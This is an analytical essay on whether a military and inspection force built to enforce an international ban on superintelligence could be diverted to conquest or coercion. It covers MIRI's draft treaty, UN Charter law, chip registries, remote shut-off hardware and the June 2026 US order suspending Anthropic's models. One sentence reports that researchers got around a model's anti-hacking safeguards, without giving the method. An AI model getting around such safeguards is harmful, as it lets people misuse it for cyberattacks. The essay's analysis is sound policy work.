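# Whether a force built to prevent global catastrophe can be diverted to other ends

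## The proposed force and the worry about it

Some technologies look dangerous enough that people propose to stop them by force, in other countries if necessary. The clearest current case is superintelligence, artificial intelligence (AI) substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. A number of researchers expect that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want an international ban, backed by an enforcement force for use against governments that refuse it. An enforcement force is the people, weapons, intelligence, cyber tools and legal powers that governments assemble to stop a prohibited activity. One state, several states or an international body may hold it.

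Such a force normally has a mandate, the legal or political authority that sets who may use it, for what purpose and until when. The worry is that its holders will use it for something else, such as taking territory, toppling a government, gaining access to oil or pressuring a rival. Diversion is the use of an enforcement force for an end its mandate does not cover, where assembling the force for its original end made that use possible, cheaper or easier to justify.

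### Why anyone proposes force

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, starts the case for force from how far the harm would spread. He argues that a product that endangers only its willing customers is a matter between them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can each try their own rules. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, it calls for treaties. Yudkowsky puts superintelligence in this last group because a system trained in Iceland could kill everybody, even if data centres were illegal everywhere else. He adds that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay that outcome rather than save 5% of the people.

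The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause on others, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A ban with gaps may be worse than it looks because, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team points out, reckless developers would carry on while cautious ones slowed down.

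Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would rely mostly on persuasion. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* presents the race as a race to suicide, which no government would want to be in if it understood the danger. But they accept military force by the signatories if a government doesn't understand the danger or thinks the odds worth taking. The nuclear record gives some support to their view that persuasion may not be enough. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The treaty and the pressure around it may well have delayed North Korea, but they did not stop it from getting a weapon it badly wanted.

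The case for the force depends on the danger being real. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they think even that should be enough to motivate a halt. Someone who finds the danger fanciful sees no need for the force, so even a small risk of diversion is reason enough for them to reject it.

The job would also be large. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that many. Outside monitored sites, they would forbid any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025. They would restrict research too, citing an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of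 three each year. Whoever enforced such a ban would have to inspect a great many buildings and be able to reach nearly all of them.

### Who would hold the force

Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal in a March 2023 essay for *TIME*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. The essay argued that governments should agree to ban large training runs, track every graphics processor sold, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster. It also asked nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs. It did not propose a new army, since the states that had agreed to the ban would use their own air forces.

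Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 13 April 2026 in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He argues mainly against private violence, which he thinks is both wrong and useless. He thinks state force differs because people can predict it and avoid it, as they avoid prison by paying their taxes. He imagines North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. In his view, the United States and China should first say plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the building with conventional weapons if it stays open, and should then do so if diplomacy fails.

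MIRI's draft treaty would create an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, to govern the agreement. A technical body would track chips and coordinate inspections, but it would have no soldiers and would depend on members' intelligence services for much of its information. Members would carry out any use of force under an article that permits "Protective Actions" (sabotage, seizure or military attack against a forbidden project) but forbids using them as a pretext for conquest or regime change. A pretext is a stated reason for using force that is not the actual reason. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes escalating responses, from sanctions through cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. A state that left the treaty could still be targeted if it then raced to build superintelligence.

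*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power holds its own force and judges for itself when to use it. The methods escalate from spying to corrupting training runs, attacking power plants and launching missiles at data centres. At the highest level of escalation, states threaten assets that have nothing to do with AI.

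A more one-sided version appeared in September 2026, when Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considered what Washington should do if China were about to reach artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* recounts that he listed sabotage, cyberattack and, as the last and most dangerous option, bombing. These are much the same tools as in the MIRI draft, but MIRI wants nobody to build such AI, whereas Stokes is worried about the United States coming second.

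### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

No treaty like the one MIRI drafted exists, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one is missing. They suggest building up to a treaty in stages, starting with transparency measures.

The US government has begun to treat AI as a security matter. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June 2026, describes an executive order on voluntary reviews of new models before release, and export controls that led the company Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its strongest systems. The essay objects that neither measure addresses the building of superintelligence itself.

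In September several heads of AI companies asked for a slowdown. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece but a useful chronicle, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the call and that Altman and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump answered that whoever wins AI wins. Company heads later took their warnings to the UN Security Council, and Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to open a channel for talking about AI. According to Common Dreams' *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, Trump continued to oppose government or international regulation, and the companies signed a voluntary commitment with no supervisory body.

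The two governments that would have to lead a ban are talking, which is some progress, but they are a long way from authorising each other's air forces. Mutual sabotage requires no agreement. A single government could begin it tomorrow on its own judgement, so the version with the fewest rules is the easiest to bring about.

### The law on using force

Force across borders is illegal by default. Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that nearly every state has joined, members must not threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Because the article covers threats, a standing promise to bomb unmonitored data centres needs a legal basis even if it is never carried out.

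One exception is self-defence under Article 51, which preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". The state must immediately report what it does to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. MIRI's draft relies on this article, on the reasoning that superintelligence would arrive too fast for anyone to wait for an attack. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but the draft stretches the article much further, because the builders of a forbidden data centre may not intend to attack anybody. If Article 51 were read loosely enough to cover them, any government that felt threatened by what a neighbour was building could invoke it too.

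The other exception is authorisation by the Security Council under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that a threat to the peace exists. It can then order sanctions and other measures short of force under Article 41 or, if it judges those inadequate, authorise military action under Article 42. Such a decision takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto action against itself.

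The Council could therefore lawfully approve a strike on a small country with no powerful ally, but never one on the United States or China, where most of the frontier work happens. The Council also has no army. The Charter's drafters expected states to provide it with troops by special agreement, but no state ever concluded one, so in practice the Council authorises willing governments to use their own forces. National militaries would enforce a ban whichever legal route it took.

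A treaty could partly resolve this by having its members promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but that promise would not bind countries that never signed.

### The worry as an argument

Laid out in steps, the worry runs like this:

1. A force able to stop a determined state can do other things as well.
2. The governments that hold it have other interests.
3. Holding the force, along with a reason for using it that others respect, makes other uses more likely.
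4. The known limits on such uses are imperfect.
5. So anyone weighing the proposal has to count the expected harm of diversion, and that harm may outweigh the benefit.

The first two are hard to deny. To make Yudkowsky's threat to North Korea believable, a coalition must be able to find a hidden building, get a missile through to it and deter a nuclear-armed government from hitting back. A coalition that can do that to North Korea can do it to most countries, for most reasons. The Stokes report is a fair sample of the other interests involved. The same missile could destroy a Chinese data centre so that nobody builds superintelligence or so that America builds it first. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing data centres in the United States.

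The argument depends mostly on the claim that the force and the reason together make other uses more likely. The force makes it easier to act, and the reason provides cover. Superintelligence would be unusually good cover because the evidence would often be secret, the deadline short and the stakes as high as possible. A forbidden cluster could fit in a modest building, so after a strike outsiders might have only rubble to inspect.

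The blog essay *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* (2026), which discusses MIRI's proposal, makes a related point. It argues that ambitious politicians use crises as pretexts for wider power, so a body created for an urgent global problem needs the narrowest possible mandate. Its main example is Franklin Roosevelt's expansion of the federal government during the Great Depression. This is weak evidence about armies, because starting a welfare programme is very different from invading a country, and many Americans would dispute the history. The essay's remark about the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is more useful. It argues that if activists used the agency to press feminism on Iran, the agency would lose its credibility and Iran would end up with nuclear weapons. Diverting the force would likewise weaken the ban as well as harm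 the country attacked, because countries that suspect the inspectors of picking targets for some other war will hide their chips.

Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful and unlawful force helps define the limits on its use. If the force hits only those who build forbidden data centres, a government can stay safe by not building one. The force has been diverted if a government obeys and missiles hit it anyway. Yudkowsky attributes predictable force to a "high-functioning ideal state" and grants that not all actual countries qualify. A commenter under the post objects that states often use force capriciously, especially where their executives have made a habit of exceptions to the rules. The problem is harder between countries, because no police force stands above the great powers. Scher and colleagues foresee the abuse and let members complain about it, but the complaint goes to a council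 whose founding members are the two states best able to commit it. Scher and colleagues also concede that no agreement can prevent a party from doing what it thinks its own security requires.

The conclusion rests on comparing the harm from diversion with the benefit of the force, and it is weaker than it may sound. If the force would remove a sizeable chance of human extinction, a few extra small wars, however terrible, would not outweigh that benefit. The worry would be decisive only if diversion could also set off a war between great powers or wreck the ban, or if the force would not have stopped superintelligence.

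### The "no new capability" reply

Defenders of enforcement answer that a treaty relying on its members' existing forces adds no capability, so whatever those forces might do to Venezuela or Taiwan, they could do already. The great powers already have bombers, submarines, spies and hackers. The United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without an AI treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues say that mutual sabotage already describes the position of the AI superpowers, with no need for lengthy negotiations.

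A further reply is that, if states are going to sabotage one another's AI projects anyway, a treaty would mostly restrain force they would otherwise use with no stated purpose and no review.

This argument is right about the missiles, and it answers any worry about a new world army. It is less convincing about the rest of the force, which would give the United States and China a kind of access to other countries' computing that neither has today. Under MIRI's draft, members would declare and consolidate their chips, admit inspectors to suspect sites within 24 hours and host auditors from the two countries in some high-risk organisations. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, unfiltered.

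At present, a government that bombs a foreign data centre has to justify itself to everyone and prepare for retaliation. The treaty would also change this, because members would agree beforehand that such strikes can be legitimate and promise not to punish those that met its conditions.

The reply is also in tension with the case for having a ban at all. If the bombers already exist and rogue projects would still go ahead, then the treaty has to supply the willingness to use the bombers. Yudkowsky makes this point when he says the great powers must convince everyone that they fear superintelligence more than they dislike using military force. People who worry about diversion fear that governments, once they have that willingness, might also use force for other ends.

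## What counts as diverting a force, and which tools can be diverted

If a government would have invaded its neighbour with or without a ban on superintelligence, the invasion is no argument against the ban. So a use outside the mandate counts as diversion only if assembling the force made that use possible, easier to carry out or easier to justify.

Checking a use against a mandate requires knowing what ends the mandate covers and what end the use served. Mandates are often vague and governments hide their reasons, but there is a text to read and an event to investigate. The condition about the build-up is harder to check, because doing so requires comparing what happened with something that didn't happen.

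### What would have happened anyway

The comparison is with the world as it would have been if nobody had assembled the force. Investigators can't observe that world, but they can estimate it.

An investigator can start with timing. If a government had wanted a neighbour's oilfields for ten years and attacked only once an enforcement fleet was offshore, the fleet probably mattered. Plans that officials drew up earlier and then shelved are better evidence, especially if they wrote down why, such as too few ships, no base nearby, or no excuse their allies would accept. The investigator can also ask which ships, intelligence and overflight permissions came from the enforcement mission, and how long it would have taken to replace them. Evidence that the mission made the war easier to justify would be in speeches and votes, for example if legislators who had refused an earlier war accepted this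 one because officials told them it was about rogue data centres.

A government might plan the conquest from the beginning and use the ban to explain why it is gathering ships. The better way to test whether the ban contributed is to imagine the world without the enforcement mission and everything the government did in its name, and ask whether the government could have gathered the same ships openly for conquest. Imagining the world without the plan for conquest can make the ban seem to have played no part, because without that plan there would have been no fleet.

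Responsibility for the harm can also be partial. If the fleet brought a war forward by a month, the ban is responsible for that extra month, even though the bombers already existed, but not for the rest of the war.

### How a force gets diverted

The simplest diversion is retasking, which means giving assets already deployed for one mission a different one. Suppose a coalition has stationed a carrier group, drones, hackers and inspectors around a country it suspects of hiding chips. The carrier's captain gets new orders, and the public may hear about them only afterwards.

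A government can also divert a force by interpreting its mandate more broadly while keeping its mission. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, leaves some room for this. It would require members to assume that any unauthorised AI development over the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence, whatever the builders intended. It would also let the head of the technical body tighten some of those limits immediately, for thirty days, before the United States and China had to approve the change. Both rules are sensible, since proof of intent may come too late and AI moves quickly, but they would make it easier to treat a rival's ordinary military AI project as a forbidden one.

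Someone who stretches a mandate may sincerely believe the broad reading, but a coalition that uses a pretext is being dishonest. It says it is attacking a forbidden cluster when it does not believe the cluster exists, or does not care whether it does.

Precedent can also divert a force, though more slowly and perhaps without involving the original ships at all. Once most governments accept that a state may bomb a foreign building because of what the people inside might make, another state can use the same reasoning to justify bombing a vaccine laboratory. The legal power to strike is part of the enforcement force, so another state's use of that power for other ends can also be diversion.

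A government can also divert a force without attacking anyone. It can use the implied threat of an aircraft carrier offshore to get a better trade deal, or pass what inspectors learn to its war planners, as American intelligence did with United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. Outsiders will struggle to notice such sharing, and no one can take the information back once it has been copied.

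### Function creep

All of these routes can involve a deliberate decision to use the force for something else, but sometimes nobody makes one. In *The concept of function creep*, the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's intended job that transforms the system without people noticing and is open to dispute for that reason. Each step looks like a small extension of the one before, so people never have the argument that an open proposal would have caused, even though the system ends up doing something different in kind.

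A chip registry could be diverted step by step. Officials begin by recording where the chips are. They add electricity use, to catch cheating, and then customers' names, to explain the electricity use. A tax office asks for the customer list, and later a police force does too. Every official may be honest, and each may compare the new request with last year's practice instead of the original mandate. So an auditor should compare the system with what the founding governments thought they were agreeing to.

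An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that Koops's definition makes function creep sound like an exception. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect repurposing from the start. This is convincing for databases, because copying a file costs almost nothing and leaves little trace. It is much less convincing for bombers, because every sortie costs money and bombing is hard to hide. Function creep is therefore mostly a risk for the information systems used in enforcement.

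### Harms that are not diversion

If a coalition bombs a weather-forecasting centre because its analysts mistook it for a forbidden computing cluster, it has made a targeting error while pursuing the permitted end. The remedy is better intelligence. But if such strikes keep hitting one country's army, observers should start to doubt that they are errors.

Excessive enforcement also serves the permitted end, but uses far more force than necessary. For example, a coalition might destroy a city's power grid to stop a cluster that sanctions would have closed. This becomes diversion if the coalition wanted the grid destroyed for some other reason.

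A coup by the force itself is a different problem, although a literal reading of the definition would include it. In a coup, the people with the weapons disobey whoever commands them, while diversion, as the word is used here, is ordered or permitted by those in command. The two need nearly opposite remedies, because soldiers who always obey will not seize power but will carry out an order to divert the force. Since most proposals rely on existing national militaries, a ban would probably change the risk of a coup much less than the risk of diversion.

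Finally, governments don't divert a force when they openly give it a new purpose, even if the change is a terrible idea. If the members of a treaty publicly amend it to cover engineered viruses, using the procedure they all accepted when they joined, a later raid on a virus laboratory falls within the force's mandate.

### Four invented cases

The definition is hard to apply because governments seldom have just one reason for a strike. A useful test is whether an enforcer that cared only about the mandate would have hit the same target at the same time and in the same way.

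If a data centre contains a forbidden cluster and also runs the country's air defences, the single-minded enforcer would destroy it, so destroying it is not diversion, even if some generals welcome the loss of the air defences. It would be diversion if there were four forbidden clusters and the coalition attacked only this one. The coalition has also diverted the force if bombers fly through the gap in the air defences the next day to attack army bases.

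In another case, a strike destroys the chips and also kills the head of government, who was touring the building. If the planners did not know about the visit, the death is a disaster and possibly a crime, but it is not diversion. If they knew about the visit and waited for it, they diverted the force to remove a leader, since an enforcer interested only in chips would prefer to strike when the building was empty.

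Suppose officials use inspection records to design sanctions. Sanctions that punish the hiding of chips are ordinary enforcement. But if the sanctions are part of a quarrel over steel tariffs, and the officials used the records to find the factories that would be hurt most by losing their computers, this is diversion, even though no one used weapons. It is also unusually clear that the officials could not have chosen these targets without the inspections, because only inspectors could have obtained the records.

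In the last case, a navy already on its way to seize an island stops to destroy a forbidden data centre, then seizes the island. The seizure is outside the mandate, but it is not a diversion, because the navy would have sailed without the ban. It would be a diversion if allies had opened their ports because the government told them the whole voyage was about data centres, since the ban would then have made the seizure easier.

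A strike does not count as diversion if the imaginary enforcer, following only the mandate, would have carried it out too, even if the government that ordered it wants its rival to collapse. That is probably the right way to define diversion, since the strike would have happened without that motive, but it gives governments a reason to want mandates that require many strikes.

### The export-control order of June 2026

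On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a legal power built up mainly against foreign weapons programmes and armies to restrict access to two AI models made by an American company, Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

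The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with hacking. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the shutdown lasted nineteen days and that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

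Whether this was outside the mandate depends on how one reads the purposes Congress set for export controls in the U.S. Code. They include keeping items away from hostile military programmes and from people who would disrupt critical infrastructure, which plausibly covers a model that can write cyberweapons. They also include carrying out "the foreign policy of the United States", which could cover nearly anything a president wants abroad. A closing paragraph allows the power to be used only to further all the listed objectives. That requirement would rule out almost every control if read literally, but very few if read loosely.

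So the government's stated aim was probably within the mandate, and the legal problem is its method. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that use unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a customer abroad only sends a question and receives an answer. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, never leave the company's servers, so calling this an export stretches the term considerably. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on similar grounds. Even if the method was unlawful, a government that uses it to pursue a permitted end has not necessarily diverted anything.

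The order would count as diversion if its real purpose was to punish Anthropic, a suspicion that is reasonable but not established by the evidence. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But a White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Commerce then lifted it once Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and report malicious activity, and a government bent on revenge would probably have held out longer.

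The case is stronger that the government diverted the power towards controlling the release of AI at home. President Trump's 2 June executive order on voluntary reviews expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. But to escape the export controls, Anthropic also had to agree to coordinate with the government on future models. Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and launched it widely only after officials approved. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. This is leverage by threat, and deciding when an American company may sell to Americans is very different from controlling exports.

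Conner (2026) grants in *The Many Open Questions* that the original action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. OpenAI might also have agreed to a slow release without any threat, because its model had serious hacking abilities too. Outsiders cannot easily check, since the review framework was still secret when Conner wrote about it in October.

The build-up condition is easier to settle, because years of enforcement against China had given Commerce a way to shut down an American product in one evening. It acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company, in confidence and with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had regularly sent such letters to stop chip equipment reaching Chinese firms with possible links to weapons of mass destruction.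 Without that practice, the administration would have needed a new law or a weaker existing one. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

The episode also shows a weakness in the definition. A mandate that extends to "foreign policy" excludes very little, so uses that most people would call abuse will not count as diversion. When a mandate is that broad, it is fairer to compare the use with what officials told legislators the power was for.

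### Tools for watching and switching off chips

The tools a ban would need differ greatly in how fungible they are, meaning how little change or extra cost it takes to use them for other ends. Some devices are fungible by nature; for example, a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

Even a chip registry, which cannot hurt anyone on its own, could be diverted to military targeting or commercial spying. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each member would list the location, type and quantity of its larger chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update the list every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A rival's air force could use the list to locate the most valuable computers of any member that reported honestly, and a rival's companies could use it to see who is expanding. Scher and colleagues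 also want the chips gathered into fewer places, partly because that makes them easier to disable.

An administrator could make the registry less useful for other ends by encrypting exact locations until an inspection is due. Keeping AI chips in separate buildings from other computers would also help, because the list would then expose less of the economy. The draft asks members to aim for this separation because it makes checking easier, but the idea might be dropped if it proves too inconvenient.

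Inspectors can learn things that aren't on any list, such as a company's training code, the layout of a military site, or which engineer might work for a foreign intelligence service for money. Again, the countries that let inspectors in bear the risk. Under the draft, the host supervises and logs access to training data, inspectors may not take data or storage devices away, and sensitive sites can allow less physical access. These rules would prevent much of the copying, but inspectors would still remember what they saw. Instruments that report only whether a forbidden training run is under way would therefore be a bigger improvement.

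Remote shut-off would be much more powerful. The draft allows for devices that let its US-Chinese Executive Council disable chips whose use it cannot verify. In *Part III* of a series on controls built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider hardware that needs a continuing licence to operate. They warn that if one bloc designed the mechanism for another bloc's chips, it could plant flaws and use them to restrict those chips in unexpected ways. The fear is plausible, as people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening encryption standards. One of their remedies is to fit each device with two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs disagree. Another possible safeguard is a licence that needs several states' approval.

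For a ban on superintelligence, the most useful change might be to limit what the switch can disable. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. A control that could only slow those connections would stop a forbidden training run but leave a hospital's existing software working, so it would be of little use for coercing the hospital's government. The conditions for using the switch can also be narrow. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order models slowed or shut down after catastrophic incidents. Someone could exaggerate or misdescribe an incident to justify such an order, but would still have to point to one.

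### Sabotage, seizure and air strikes

Saboteurs can design malicious code to damage only one kind of target, but the access they gain to deliver it can be used for other ends. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, spread to many computers but did its damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Saboteurs could likewise write code that corrupts only large training runs. But a team that has broken into an electricity company to cut off a data centre can also cut off the surrounding city, and it can do this to any country with a networked grid, including countries that never built a forbidden cluster. Confining saboteurs to the chips and training software would help, but sabotage is secret, so outsiders would have trouble confirming that they had kept to those targets.

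A force that can seize chips on their way to a forbidden project can also seize shipments of oil, weapons or food. Countries that import a great deal by sea and have weak navies are the most exposed. Even the legal embargo in the draft would affect industries other than AI. Its category of "advanced computer chips" starts at 28 nanometres, a manufacturing standard common in cars and household electronics. Members could sell such chips to countries outside the treaty only with the technical body's permission, so the embargo might harm those countries' car industries as well as their AI laboratories.

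Warships are also poorly suited to catching AI chips, which are light and expensive and can easily travel by air. Customs officers at airports would do better, as would controls at the factories, since the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues. If a government says it needs a naval blockade to stop chip smuggling, there is reason to ask what else the ships are for. A mandate that covered only listed goods and required the prompt release of all other cargo would make seizure less useful for starving a rival.

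Air strikes are the easiest tool to divert. A missile that can hit a data centre can also hit a ministry, and any air campaign would use the same aircraft, tankers and satellites. They threaten nearly any country without strong air defences or nuclear weapons. Changing the missile can do little to reduce this risk, but limiting the size of the force can. A few missiles could wreck a data centre, which is a large, fragile building that cannot move, while conquest requires a long campaign and then soldiers on the ground. A force with few missiles and no troops would therefore be nearly useless for taking territory, though it could still kill a president with a single missile.

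### Coercion without conquest

The tools most specific to AI are the least useful for conquest, because neither a list of chip serial numbers nor the ability to switch off a country's chips lets anyone occupy its territory.

Switching off the chips could still do great damage to a country that relies on AI for its banking, medicine and government offices. The June shutdown was a mild example, since it removed two models and left customers free to use others. Even so, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) interpreted it as a warning to the world against building its future on American AI. A government that controlled the chips could take away every model at once. Mentioning that possibility might be enough to win concessions in a negotiation over fishing rights or military bases.

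Normally this sort of power fades, because countries that fear a supplier look for another one. Under the draft treaty they would have trouble finding one, because only members could own the relevant chips, and only under supervision, and the technical body would have to authorise any sale.

A shut-off switch also threatens different countries from the ones air strikes are meant to frighten. Yudkowsky defends lawful force on the grounds that a government can stay safe by obeying. That holds fairly well for missiles aimed at forbidden buildings, but a switch gives its holders the most power over governments that have obeyed by declaring their chips and letting somebody fit it. Brazil or Japan, with every cluster registered, would have a great deal to fear from the switch, while North Korea, running old stolen chips in a hidden building, would have little.

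## Whether having a force makes other uses of it more likely

Plenty of well-armed governments leave their neighbours alone. So although it sounds like common sense that a ready force and a respected reason lead governments to use force for other ends, the claim needs an argument and some evidence.

### A model with invented numbers

A hypothetical government repeatedly has opportunities to use force for its own ends, for example over a disputed island, against a hostile president next door or against a rival's pipeline. Acting on any of them has three drawbacks. Deployment is the expense and delay of getting ships, aircraft and intelligence into place. Justification is the political burden of explaining the attack to voters, legislators and allies. Expected retaliation is the harm other countries might do in response, weighted by its probability. The government attacks when the benefit to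 itself outweighs all three combined.

Suppose the benefit of an opportunity to use the force is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Deployment reduces that benefit by 4, and justification and retaliation reduce it by 2 each. The government therefore acts only on opportunities worth more than 8, which is 20% of them. In general, if the reductions add up to C, it acts on a share of 1 − C/10.

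Now the government assembles a force to stop rogue data centres. With ships and aircraft already nearby, deployment for some other end might cost 1 instead of 4. The total then falls to 5, and the government takes half its opportunities. The ban may also make the force easier to use politically, because it offers an excuse and its members have promised not to punish permitted strikes. If justification and retaliation fall to 1 each, the total is 3 and the government takes 70% of its opportunities.

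| Situation | Deployment | Justification | Retaliation | Total cost | Opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No force assembled | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Force in place | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 50% |
| Force in place, with a respected reason | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 70% |

The United States already has such a force, so it starts at 50%. A ban would not be responsible for the rise from 20% to 50%, and defenders of enforcement are right that a treaty adds no new capability. But they overlook the rise from 50% to 70%, which requires no new weapons. If such a government meets ten opportunities to attack in a decade, it will on average take seven of them instead of five. The two extra attacks would be for things it did not want very badly, worth between 3 and 5, because it would have attacked for anything more valuable anyway.

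An even spread of benefits probably favors the defenders too much, since most opportunities for conquest are presumably worth little and only a few are worth a lot. If the likelihood of each value instead declines steadily from its highest point at 0 to zero at 10, the share taken becomes (1 − C/10)², and the three situations give 4%, 25% and 49%. A respected reason now raises the share from 25% to 49% for a government that is already armed, but only from 4% to 16% for one that still faces the full deployment cost of 4. It therefore adds more attacks when a government already has a strong military, and nearly every proposal for enforcing a ban relies on strong militaries.

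The effect also depends on the target. If the expected loss from retaliation is 10, the government takes no opportunities, however cheap its ships and however good its excuse. So a ban would do little to make an attack on Russia or China more likely. The extra attacks would fall mainly on countries with weak armed forces and few powerful friends.

The costs could also rise. Ships watching a data centre cannot also blockade an island, and a government that has promised to use its force only against forbidden AI may suffer more if others catch it breaking the promise. Someone who expects the treaty to make other uses harder to justify, on balance, should raise the cost of justification. If that cost were 3 instead of 2, an armed government would take 40% of its opportunities in the simple version, fewer than it takes now. The arithmetic cannot show whether the costs would rise or fall.

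### How one use makes the next one cheaper

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) argues that taking one step can make a government more likely to take the next, even though it could stop after the first. For example, someone who finds gun registration acceptable might still oppose it because it could make confiscation more likely. Confiscating guns is expensive when the police don't know who owns them, and a register removes much of that expense. Some voters who thought confiscation wasn't worth the original cost may support it at the lower one, even though their views on guns haven't changed.

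The same goes for knowledge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, part of a blog serialisation of the article, points out that people starting any new project have to learn how to do it and risk doing it badly. An air force that has destroyed one hidden data centre has worked out the refuelling, obtained permission to fly over the countries in between and had its lawyers write a memo. It can reuse most of that work to attack a different sort of building in the same region.

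Volokh also describes a slope that begins with the need to enforce a ban. His example is marijuana. Some people would rather keep it legal but, once it is illegal, would prefer strict enforcement to a law that everybody ignores. With invented numbers, the effect can be surprisingly large. Take a parliament of 100 members:

- 35 want a harsh ban most, then a light one, then none.
- 25 want a light ban most, then none, then a harsh one.
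- 20 want no ban most, then a light one, then a harsh one.
- 20 want no ban most, but would choose a harsh ban over a light one.

Suppose a parliament would reject a harsh ban in favor of no ban by 65 votes to 35, but would choose a light ban over no ban by 60 to 40. Once the light ban is law, the parliament votes 55 to 45 to make it harsh, and so ends up with a policy it would have rejected at the start. Similarly, a coalition that began enforcing a ban on superintelligence with inspectors and sanctions could soon have a much larger force. Harsher enforcement would not itself be diversion, but the larger force would be available for other ends.

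The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* advises legislators to ask how much easier or harder a proposal would make later ones. That is good advice, but making a further use easier leads to that use only if somebody wants it. Nearly every country registers cars, which would make confiscating them quite easy, but hardly any country wants to.

A force's own organisation may look for other uses for it, since an idle unit has trouble defending its budget. The pressure can also come from civilians, while the people who would do the fighting hold back. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025) recounts a 1993 argument over intervening in Bosnia, in which Madeleine Albright, a diplomat who later became Secretary of State, asked General Colin Powell what was the point of "this superb military that you're always talking about" if the United States couldn't use it. Powell,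 who led the armed forces, was sceptical of intervening.

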